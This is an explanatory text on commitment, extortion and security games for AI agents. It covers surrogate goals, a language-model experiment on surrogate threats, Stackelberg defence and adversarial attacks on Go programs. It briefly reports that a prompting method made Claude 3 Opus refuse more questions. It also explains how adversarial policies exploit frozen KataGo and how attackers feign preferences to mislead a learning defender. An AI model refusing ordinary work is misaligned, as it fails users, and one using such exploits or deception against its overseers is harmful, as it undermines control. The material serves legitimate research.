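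Hiding its objective protects the target only in some cases. Suppose the business is sure the competitor would follow through, but the competitor doesn't know whether the advertisements would cost the business $60 or $300. If the two are equally likely, the competitor demands just under $300. Half the time it collects that amount and half the time it spends $100 on the advertisements, so it gains about $100 on average, compared with just under $60 from the smaller demand. Secrecy then helps neither type of business, because one that would lose $300 pays nearly all of it, and one that would lose $60 refuses and suffers the harm. If the chance of a $300 loss is below 40%, however, the competitor demands just under $60, and secrecy saves the more vulnerable business $240.

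### Extortion, hard bargaining and trade

Two questions distinguish extortion from most similar cases, including Miller and colleagues' examples of the $80 demand and the café latte.

| What happens if the agent refuses | Is the agent worse off than if the two had never met? | Does following through hurt the other side? |
|---|---|---|
| The café keeps the latte | No | No |
| The bargainer walks away from the $100 | No | Yes |
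| The competitor runs hostile advertisements | Yes | Yes |
| A competitor opens a profitable shop next door | Yes | No |

Only the hostile advertisements are extortion as defined here. The demand for $80 resembles extortion because the bargainer would also do better to settle for less than to follow through. The competitor's talk of a shop next door is a warning, since the competitor wants to open the shop anyway.

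Extortion and trade also differ in when they cost money. *Credible commitments*, a discussion of deterrence and coercion, points out that a threat is costly to its maker if it fails, while a promise is costly if it succeeds. A café has to hand over a latte when the customer pays, but an extortionist whose victim pays has nothing to supply.

These tests are hard to write into an objective. Suppose a supplier that has given the business a month's credit for years now demands cash before delivery. The business is worse off than last month, but no worse off than if it had never met the supplier, and the agent needs to know which comparison to make. The other side's motives are also easy to disguise. The hostile competitor could find a client who would pay for the advertisements, making them ordinary business. And as Miller and colleagues note, an agent that never wants to give in to blackmail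 may still need to pay some of its enemies to become allies.

Baumann's 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* says it is quite difficult to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides. An agent that refuses good deals because it mistakes them for threats can lose about as much as it would to extortion. Suppose that, of every hundred requests, one is a demand that would extract $100 and the other 99 are deals worth $5 each to the business. An agent that wrongly refuses a fifth of the deals loses $99, almost as much as the extortionist would have taken.

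### Paying or refusing

If the threat is certain, paying $100 is better than losing $300. But the agent's policy also affects who threatens it. If everyone knows that the agent pays, each potential threatener takes $100. If everyone knows that it refuses, threateners who respond to incentives leave it alone, because they would have to spend $100 on advertisements and get nothing back. Others will threaten it and follow through anyway, whether from spite, by mistake or because they committed themselves too early. If these make up a share *q* of potential threateners, the agent loses 300*q* on average by refusing. Refusal is better when

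300*q* < 100,

so *q* must be below one third.

In general, refusal is better only if *q* is below the demand divided by the harm, so a small demand backed by a large threat is the hardest to refuse. If the competitor asked for only $30, *q* would have to be below 10%.

The calculation assumes that paying doesn't attract new threateners. Suppose there are ten potential threateners, five of whom ignore incentives. The agent loses $1,500 by refusing all of them and $1,000 by paying them. If news of the payments attracts ten more, paying costs $2,000 and refusing is better.

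To be deterred, threateners also have to believe that the agent will refuse. The competitor gains $100 if the agent pays and loses $100 if it has to advertise, so threatening is worthwhile if it thinks the chance of refusal is below one half. An agent that will refuse but can't prove it in advance may suffer the harm repeatedly. Suppose 20% of threateners ignore incentives, and some of the others make threats because they don't believe the agent, then follow through to protect their reputations. Refusal is then better only if fewer than one in six of the others do this.

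The share *q* may rise as threateners adapt. A gang that attacks thousands of victims has reason to punish each one who refuses, because this frightens the rest. Refusing slightly more than half the time would deter the competitor, much as random refusals deter unfair bargainers. But the agent must also recognise threats. If it mistakes them for ordinary deals and so pays more than half the time, extortion remains profitable, and threateners will learn which disguises work.

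A visible dislike of giving in can make an agent's refusal believable. This dislike acts as a penalty the agent counts against paying. If a threatener demands $100 and will certainly cause $300 of harm if refused, the agent prefers to refuse when the penalty is equivalent to more than $200. But a threatener who can cause $1,000 of harm can still get the $100 unless the penalty is above $900. A very large penalty makes the agent refuse larger threats too, but it will then refuse even when its principal would desperately want it to pay, for example to save someone's life.

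### Lawful punishment

A tax authority demands money and threatens fines or prison. Carrying out the threat makes the taxpayer worse off and often costs the authority more than it recovers. The demand looks like extortion by both tests in the table, unless the agent treats taxes as payment for roads and courts.

Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, discusses a harder case, in which police officers threaten deadly force to stop a suspect from fleeing. Killing a person presumed innocent just to prevent an escape would be excessive. Finkelstein still considers the threat legitimate, and thinks carrying it out seems acceptable in at least some cases. A threat can therefore be legitimate even if the threatened act could not be justified on its own.

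An agent that refused everything resembling a threat would ignore taxes, fines and court orders. The prospect of punishment could not make it obey the law, which would be a serious defect in an AI system. The calculation above avoids this result because a tax authority, to deter others, punishes nearly everyone who refuses to pay. If *q* is close to 1, paying $100 in tax is better than a $300 penalty.

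But the same reasoning tells the agent to pay a gang that always follows through, which encourages gangs to become more ruthless. Designers could make an exception for lawful authorities, but the agent would then have to judge whether a demand really comes from one and whether that authority has the power to make it. Fraudsters already pose as tax collectors, and a known exception would give them another reason to do so.

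### Small chances of enormous harm

An agent that weighs harms by their probability can also be vulnerable to threats it considers almost certainly false. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a small payment and threatens an astronomical harm. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it rational to act as if God exists. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system that cares only about paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the system pays.

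If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real, it will pay $100 to avoid any harm it considers worse than losing $100 trillion. If the threatened harm is too small, the stranger can threaten a greater one. Unlike an ordinary extortionist, this kind of mugger needs no ability to cause harm and only has to make a claim, so an agent that pays could face an unlimited number of such muggers.

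One solution is to cap the harm that the objective can register. With a cap of $1 billion, a one-in-a-trillion threat carries an expected loss of at most a tenth of a cent, and the agent pays $100 only if the chance is above one in ten million. However, the agent then ignores any harm beyond the cap. The agent could instead lower its probability estimate as the claimed harm grows. If it at least halves the estimate each time the claimed harm doubles, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating.

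Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could publicly change its objective so that it enjoys taking revenge on such muggers, or stops caring about the unlikely disasters they threaten. Revenge deters only people who think the agent can find and punish them. Ignoring the disasters works better against empty claims, but the agent must still respond to unlikely dangers that are real, such as fires and epidemics.

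### Giving threateners a harmless target

The paperclip maximiser could also benefit from its enemies. Miller and colleagues suppose that it expects to meet hostile agents and visibly changes its objective so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips. But the changed agent would waste effort preventing green paperclips, and an enemy that understood the trick might attack the original goal instead. Baumann discusses a similar idea and regards it as particularly brittle.

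A more modest version of this idea is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threateners will target it instead of what the agent's principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term a year later.

In the advertising example, the business tells its agent to care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the competitor spending $100 on hostile advertisements. The competitor can now threaten to burn its own money.

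| | If the agent pays | If the agent refuses and the competitor follows through |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to advertise | Business loses $100, competitor gains $100 | Business loses $300, competitor loses $100 |
| Threat to burn $100 | Business loses $100, competitor gains $100 | Business loses nothing, competitor loses $100 |

If the agent pays 80% of the time in both cases, the competitor earns $60 on average from either threat, so the surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion. It does reduce the business's average loss from $140 to $80, because the business is no longer harmed when extortion fails.

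Because the competitor doesn't lose, it has no reason to resist the change. Baumann warns that if an agent adopts an objective that leaves threateners worse off, they might punish it for this by targeting its original goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar point about commitments in general in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). Other players may have bound themselves to retaliate against any commitment that clearly harms them, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion.

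The surrogate goal works only if the competitor notices it. Otherwise the competitor will threaten to advertise as before, and the business will be no better off. A competitor that notices the goal but is indifferent between the two threats may still threaten to advertise. The business could make its agent slightly less willing to pay in response to that threat, but this would also change how the agent responds to competitors that haven't noticed the surrogate goal.

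The surrogate goal must also be stable. Once the agent cares about burning money, it has reason to hide that fact or to deflect threats again, onto another goal. Baumann suggests that the agent could value keeping the surrogate goal for its own sake. An owner who learns that the competitor is only threatening to burn money will also want to overrule the agent and refuse the demand. A competitor that expects this will go back to threatening advertisements.

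The substitute target also has to be affordable for threateners. Baumann's example is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such a sphere almost never exists, so the goal wouldn't interfere with the agent's ordinary work. But it would weigh almost 900 kilograms and cost tens of millions of dollars, so most threateners would find the original target cheaper. Burning money avoids this problem because the competitor can burn exactly what the advertisements would have cost. It can also burn more to make a bigger threat, without having to threaten the original target as well.

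Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise the idea to what they call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, however the players' representatives would have played it. In their example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each sends a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war. The countries can agree to send no armies and tell their commissions to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choices as before and should make the same decisions, but conflicting demands do no harm. This assumes that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way.

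Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study what players can achieve if they can also burn or transfer money. In one version of chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The players agree to a substitute game that moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so each loses only 2 in a crash. The gains come partly from an outcome the players would never reach on their own, in which one concedes completely and the other pays compensation. Both players benefit even if they disagree about who would have swerved, but they must be able to make binding agreements.

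### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn as much money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

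They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model trained to do the translation.

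In the three-step procedure, the model that makes the decision never learns that the original threat was harmless. If it knew, it might be less willing to give in, and threateners would have less reason to switch to the surrogate.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model had given in to the ordinary threat. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was almost as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged.

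Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 further scenarios to look for side effects. In these, someone could prevent money from burning, but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by slightly more than 5% when models could reason before answering, and by more than 10% when they could not. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The three-step procedure had little or no effect on such scores, and Oesterheld and colleagues favour it overall.

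These results show that the behaviour is feasible, but they come from very old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus). Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and it refused so many translations that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow the simple prompt much better. The researchers also had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, because in early trials even strong models often gave in to them as readily as to real ones.

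The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business could also call the police or run its own advertisements, and the equivalent response to burning money isn't obvious. The experiment also didn't include a threatener choosing between the two kinds of threat, so it doesn't show that anyone would switch.

### Making the surrogate goal believable

People usually learn what an agent values by watching what it does. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that this conflicts with good surrogate goal design, because an agent ignores a well-designed surrogate goal unless somebody makes a threat. An agent that protects its sales every day gives plenty of evidence that it cares about them, but almost no evidence that it cares about the surrogate goal. It could spend some money pursuing the surrogate goal to prove that it is real, but that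 would waste part of the benefit.

Designers could avoid this waste by making the agent's goals open to inspection, which nobody can yet do fully for language models. The three-step procedure might be easier to check than a fine-tuned model because its translation step is visible, but a competitor would still need to know that the business was using it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards by observing how the game was played, such as a promise not to take certain actions. A deposit like the one in the entry game could make such a promise believable beforehand.

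Even a believable surrogate goal can fail if the competitor has private information about its own costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem mathematically. Suppose the competitor secretly owns a newspaper and can run the $100 of advertisements for $60. If the agent pays 80% of the time, threatening to advertise earns this competitor $68 on average, while threatening to burn $100 earns it $60. The agent would have to pay 84% of the time when threatened with burning to make that threat equally attractive.

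That raises the business's average loss to other competitors from $80 to $84, but lowers its loss to the newspaper owner from $140 to $84. The change is worthwhile if more than about 7% of threateners have such an advantage, provided that paying more often doesn't attract many new ones. Surrogate threats may attract more threateners anyway if they are legal, because threatening to burn one's own money may not lead to a lawsuit, as spreading false rumours can.

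Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda leaves this question open. An agent that already cares about the surrogate has a reason to avoid provoking threats against it. If the business instead decides how stubborn its agent will be after arranging for every threat to be harmless, it risks less by making the agent more stubborn, and the competitor may refuse to go along with the arrangement.

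## Defending against an attacker who can predict the defender

An extortionist would rather collect a payment than carry out the threat, so the extortionist and the victim can sometimes both gain if the threat is aimed at something harmless. A burglar and a guard can't make a similar arrangement, because whatever one gains the other loses. In such a pure conflict, the defender has to assume that the attacker will use anything it can predict about the defender.

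### One guard and two targets

A guard protects two targets, A (worth 3) and B (worth 1), but can stand at only one of them. The attacker picks one target and gains its value if it is unguarded, and nothing otherwise. The table shows the attacker's gain, which equals the defender's loss.

| | Attacker tries A | Attacker tries B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard stands at A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard stands at B | 3 | 0 |

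Suppose the defender draws lots each night, posting the guard at A with probability 3/4 and at B otherwise. An attempt on A succeeds a quarter of the time, and the attacker then takes 3, for an average loss of 0.75. An attempt on B succeeds three quarters of the time, and the attacker then takes 1, so the average loss is also 0.75. The defender can publish these odds and its full utility function without raising its average loss.

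An attacker who can see where the guard is standing does better. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker takes 1 from B every night. If the guard keeps drawing lots without realising that the attacker is watching, the attacker takes 1 on three nights out of four and 3 on the other, an average of 1.5 a night. A regular rota of three nights at A and one at B loses just as much once the attacker has worked it out. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that the attacker can see the guard, the guard does best to stay at A.

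The attacker has a guarantee of its own. If it tries A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, it gains 0.75 on average wherever the guard stands, even if the defender knows these odds. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has a number that both sides can guarantee. Let *x* be the defender's strategy, *y* the attacker's, and *L*(*x*, *y*) the defender's expected loss. The minimax theorem states that

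min over *x* of (max over *y* of *L*(*x*, *y*)) = max over *y* of (min over *x* of *L*(*x*, *y*)).

On the left side of the equation, the defender reveals its strategy first and the attacker responds as well as it can. On the right side, the attacker reveals its strategy first. The theorem holds when two players have exactly opposed interests, each has a finite number of actions, and both can randomise. Without randomness, the two sides can differ. For example, a defender who must name the guard's position first loses 1, while an attacker who must name a target first gains nothing.

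In a pure conflict, the defender isn't harmed if the attacker knows its objective, or even its random strategy, provided that strategy is the right one. The defender loses when the attacker can predict its actual action. However, the strategy that provides this guarantee doesn't take advantage of a foolish attacker. One who tries A every night still averages 0.75, although the guard could have stopped every attempt by staying at A.

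### Binding a leader to a random strategy

In most security problems, the two sides' interests conflict only partly. Suppose a port decides whether to let a shipper's cargo through (Up) or inspect it (Down), and the shipper decides whether to smuggle (Left) or comply (Right). The port loses 1 if it inspects and another 2 if the shipper smuggles. The shipper gains 1 if it smuggles and isn't inspected, or if it complies and is inspected, which earns it a certificate. The table lists the port's payoff first.

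| | Left: smuggle | Right: comply |
|---|---|---|
| Up: wave through | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down: inspect | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Whatever the shipper does, the port's payoff is 1 higher if it doesn't inspect. A shipper that knows this expects no inspection and smuggles, so the port gets a payoff of 2. As in the entry game, merely announcing an inspection doesn't help.

Now suppose the port is the leader, which commits to a strategy before the shipper, the follower, decides. If the port commits to Down, the shipper complies and the port gets 3. The port does better by mixing Up and Down equally. The shipper then expects ½ whether it smuggles or complies, and if it breaks the tie in the port's favour by complying, the port gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5. If the port instead chooses Up 49% of the time, the shipper prefers to comply, so the port gets 3.49 without relying on a tie. The port's Stackelberg value,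 the most it can secure by choosing which strategy to commit to, is therefore 3.5. The port's objective was just as visible as before and did not change, but its payoff rose from 2 to 3.5 because it could commit to a strategy.

The port has to keep to the lottery, even though it would save 1 by skipping an inspection once the shipper has decided to comply. The shipper must also know the odds of inspection but not the day's result. If it could find out the result, it would comply on inspection days and smuggle on the others, and the port would average 2.5, less than it gets by always inspecting.

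Changing the agent's objective, as the penalty does in the entry game, can't easily achieve the same result. If the port gives its agent a penalty above 1 for waving cargo through, the agent always inspects, which is worth 3 to the port. A penalty of exactly 1 makes the agent indifferent, but nothing in its objective leads it to choose each action half the time. To get 3.5, the port has to bind the agent to the lottery itself or penalise it for departing from the lottery.

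In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir proved that a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both sides choose at once. If ties leave several payoffs possible, the comparison applies to the whole range. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which the players follow signals from a shared random device such as a traffic light. The basic reason is that the leader could always commit to the strategy it would have used in the equilibrium, and may find a better one.

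The proof assumes two players, a leader who can randomise, and a follower who sees the leader's strategy and plays a best reply to it. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. Randomising matters because a guard who can commit only to a fixed position loses 1 instead of 0.75. The guarantee covers only the leader. The shipper gets 1 when the port cannot commit, but only 0.5 when the port commits to the even mix.

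### Followers that see the commitment imperfectly

A follower may have only a rough idea of what the leader has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

To see why, suppose the port can't bind itself to a lottery. It chooses Up or Down before the shipper acts, and the shipper has an informant who reports the choice correctly 99% of the time. If the shipper is sure the port will inspect, it will treat any contrary report as the informant's mistake and comply anyway. The port can then skip the inspection and get 4, so the shipper can't be sure of an inspection in equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomness is Up and Left, where the port gets 2.

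Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random strategies. They showed that the game Bagwell analysed always has a random equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the port example, the port inspects 99% of the time. The shipper complies whenever it hears of an inspection, and about 49% of the time when it hears that there is none. The port gets 2.99, almost as much as if the shipper could see everything. Another random equilibrium gives the port only 2.01, so the theory does not determine which result to expect.

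An experiment favours the more optimistic view. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes a test of four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. The researchers found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

The follower may also have to pay to look, a problem that Morgan and Várdy studied in a laboratory experiment in 2004. Suppose the shipper can pay 0.05 to learn for certain whether the port is inspecting. If it already expects an inspection, it has no reason to pay, so the port can again skip the inspection unnoticed. But in one equilibrium, the port inspects 95% of the time and the shipper pays to look half the time, complying whenever it doesn't look. The port then gets 3 on average, the full value of committing to Down. The shipper has to look often enough that the port gains nothing by skipping inspections, but it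 doesn't have to look every time.

These difficulties arise because the follower is trying to detect a single choice. If a port lets an independent auditor run its lottery, the shipper gets evidence about the rule and has less need of an informant.

### Optimal commitments that depend on a tie

The even mix gives the shipper no reason to prefer complying to smuggling. If the shipper smuggles, the port gets 1.5 instead of 3.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply that leaves the leader worse off. They proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is certain to be either a stable single action or an unstable random mix.

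A leader can usually improve its mix of actions by moving towards the ones it prefers until the follower is about to switch its response, so the best mix lies exactly at the switching point. Bulinski and colleagues also showed that the leader's possible loss at that point is unlikely to be tiny when its payoffs come from a wide range.

The port can protect itself while giving up little. At 49% Up, a shipper who smuggles loses only 0.02, so a careless or spiteful one might do it. At 40% Up, a shipper who smuggles loses 0.2, while the port's payoff from a compliant shipper falls only from 3.5 to 3.4. In practice the port should leave a margin like this, since it won't know the shipper's payoffs exactly.

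The guard doesn't need such a margin, because the attacker is indifferent between A and B and the defender loses 0.75 either way. Bulinski and colleagues note that every optimal commitment in a pure conflict is stable because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

### When secrecy is better than an announcement

Von Stengel and Zamir's result assumes that the follower knows its payoff from every outcome before it sees the leader's strategy. If it doesn't, the strategy can reveal information. Suppose one of two warehouses holds goods worth 4 and the other is empty, and only the defender knows which is which. The defender has one guard, who stops half of all attempts on the guarded warehouse.

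If the attacker can't see the guard, the defender should always guard the full warehouse. The attacker has to guess, finds the goods half the time, and gets away with them half of those times, so the average loss is 1. If the attacker can see the guard, it goes to the guarded warehouse and takes 2 on average. The defender could hide the location of the goods by placing the guard with a coin toss, but the attacker would then go to the unguarded warehouse and still take 2 on average. The defender does best to guard the empty warehouse one time in three, which still leaves an average loss of about 1.33.

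The defender could still announce its rule, "the guard stands wherever the goods are", without any loss, as long as it hides where the rule sends the guard. Undercover officers have a similar advantage over visible ones, although visible officers may be better at deterring an attack.

Secrecy also helps if the attacker's guesses are wrong. In the guard game, an attacker who believes the guard is equally likely to be at either target will try A. A defender who knows this can station the guard at A and lose nothing. But this works only until the attacker realises its mistake, whereas the 3/4 rule works even against an attacker who makes no mistakes.

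### Airport patrols

Security agencies often don't know whether an attacker has studied their patrols. If attackers watch for weeks, the agency is a leader and should choose the strategy that works best when observed. If attackers strike without watching, the two sides in effect choose at the same time, which can call for a different strategy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, worked out when the agency can ignore whether attackers have watched.

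In the basic model of Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker chooses one target, and extra protection for that target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The two sides may value the targets differently. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's best strategy when it commits first is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides choose at the same time, as long as any patrol that can protect several targets could also protect just some of them. Even if there are several equilibria, the defender can't pick the wrong one, because each of its equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with each of the attacker's. In the split of 100, by contrast, two demands for 80 are incompatible, even though each is part of an equilibrium.

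At Los Angeles International Airport, a program called ARMOR randomised where police set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and where they sent patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. Each checkpoint or dog team covers a single target, and any team can cover any target. In such a case, apart from rare coincidences in the payoffs, the defender has exactly one best strategy, and it is the same whether or not attackers are watching.

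That strategy keeps the attacker's best available result as low as possible, so it depends on what the attacker values, not the defender, and hiding the defender's objective would not change it. Korzhyk and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can see the patrol odds doesn't need to know the defender's objective, while one who can't see them has to reason from it. The defender does need to know what the attacker wants.

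The US Federal Air Marshals Service, which used a similar program called IRIS, doesn't naturally meet the condition, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which a patrol must protect two targets together. An attack on the first does the defender little harm, but an attack on the second is serious. If the patrol always covers both, the attacker chooses the second, and the defender's payoff is −2. If the attacker knows the patrol covers them only half the time, the two targets are equally attractive to the attacker. The attacker breaks the tie by choosing the first, and the defender's payoff is 9.5.

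But if the attacker can't see the schedule, the defender covers the pair all the time in equilibrium, because no one is going to attack the other targets. A marshal could in principle satisfy the condition by posing as an ordinary passenger on one of the flights, but the marshal would have to be bound not to intervene in a hijacking, and attackers would have to believe it.

In computer-generated games that did not meet the condition, the leader's strategy was still nearly always an equilibrium strategy. Attackers who can strike several targets at once are a more serious problem. Suppose losing a target would be disastrous, but a guard there would do little to limit the damage. A defender whose schedule is visible should guard it anyway, to send the attacker elsewhere. If the attacker can't see the schedule, guards there deter nobody, and the defender would rather use them where they can do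 more to limit the damage. In one example with two simultaneous attacks, the defender's payoff is −5 with a visible schedule and −12.5 in the equilibrium without one.

### Attackers that disguise what they want

A leader has to know what the follower wants in order to choose the best commitment. It may try to learn this by watching how the follower responds to different strategies, but a clever follower can respond as if it wanted something else.

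Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) show this in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* with a variation on the guard game. The attacker still values A at 3 and B at 1, but the defender loses 1 if the attacker succeeds at either. The defender's best visible strategy is again to guard A with probability 3/4. This leaves the attacker indifferent between the two and, by the usual assumption about ties, it tries A. On average, the attacker gains 0.75 and the defender loses 0.25.

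Now suppose the attacker behaves throughout the learning period as if A were worth only 1 to it. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly between them. The attacker then attacks A and gains 1.5, while the defender's loss doubles to 0.5. The defender can't tell that it was deceived, because an attacker that really valued the targets equally could have acted the same way throughout.

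Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to play its maximin strategy, the safest choice when the defender knows nothing about the attacker's aims. The defender then gains nothing from trying to learn those aims. Often the attacker's most useful lie is that the game is a pure conflict, which a defender is likely to believe.

The defender can commit to a policy for using what it learns, instead of always playing the strategy that looks best. When the attacker seems indifferent, the guard could spend 50% of the time at A and only 49% at B. An attacker that really valued the targets equally would choose B. An attacker that is only pretending must also choose B to maintain the pretense, and gains 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would have gained by being honest.

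But this adjustment is too simple to use for every apparent type of attacker, because the attacker could exaggerate its interest in A until the guard was almost never at B, and then take B for a gain of nearly 1. The defender therefore has to choose its responses to all the possible lies together. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for this, and a rougher one for when the defender does not know which types are possible. Both methods significantly improved the defender's results in randomly generated games.

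*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who knows which types of attacker are possible and how likely each is. In the paper's example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and market prices determine whether a poacher cares mainly about the first area or equally about both. A poacher of the first type gains by imitating the second. If the ranger ignores this, the ranger's average payoff is 0. If the ranger very slightly changes the patrol for the second type, so that an honest poacher of that type enters the other area, the first type no longer gains by imitation and the ranger's average payoff rises to almost 0.25.

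In other games, the loss from ignoring deception can be far larger. The best policy can also be too hard to compute, even approximately, but the problem becomes manageable if the leader may choose among strategies at random and requires that no follower gain by lying.

A follower's lie can even help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, a leader who knows that the follower will cheat has no reason to cooperate. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, and keeps up the pretence, both do better. The lie has the same effect as the agent's visible preference for keeping promises, which made Alice willing to do it a favour.

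### Frozen strategies in the game of Go

The defenders so far could calculate their best strategy, but in a complicated game nobody can, so a program has to learn a good one by practice. Developers then usually freeze the program, and anyone with a copy can play against it as often as they like to find a mistake.

Go is a pure conflict in which two players place stones on a board and try to surround territory. Programs play it far better than the best humans. In 2022 the strongest publicly available program was KataGo, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers could give a frozen copy of KataGo any position and see its response, but they couldn't see how it computed that response.

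The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the process.

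The second, more serious attack led KataGo to form a ring of stones, which the attacker surrounded and captured before KataGo detected the threat. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacking program was weak enough at Go to lose to human amateurs. Human experts learned to use the attack themselves, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

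KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training games in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the improved networks and two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table gives the main results for KataGo. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions per move, and 64 was enough for superhuman strength.

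| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
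| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |

Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on but failed against new ones. Retraining an attacker also took much less computing than training the defence, and the separately trained attacker in the last row used less than 5% as much as the defended program. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and the rules against repeating a position then prevented it from taking back the stones it needed.

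The defences had some effect. FAR.AI, the organisation behind much of this research, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the new cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the attack that won 81% at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. However, the page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the program built on a vision transformer remained vulnerable to the original cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only its equal may never encounter the odd positions a specialised attacker would create.

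Go programs still had the problem in 2026, according to one champion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reported in August that Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who once lost to AlphaGo, had described a way to beat the top programs by playing like a fool. Researchers had found the method using very weak programs, and people could copy it. Ke said it could beat even a program given a nine-stone head start. These were livestream remarks, not match results, but they fit the earlier research.

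Go programs remain much stronger than people in ordinary play. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start. Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights. The same program can therefore be superhuman against opponents who try to play well and still lose to an amateurish opponent that has studied its mistakes.

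This also happens in games other than Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on programs trained to play the fighting game *Street Fighter*. Those trained against a varied population of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player games, but a program trained specifically to beat each of them eventually won more than half the time.

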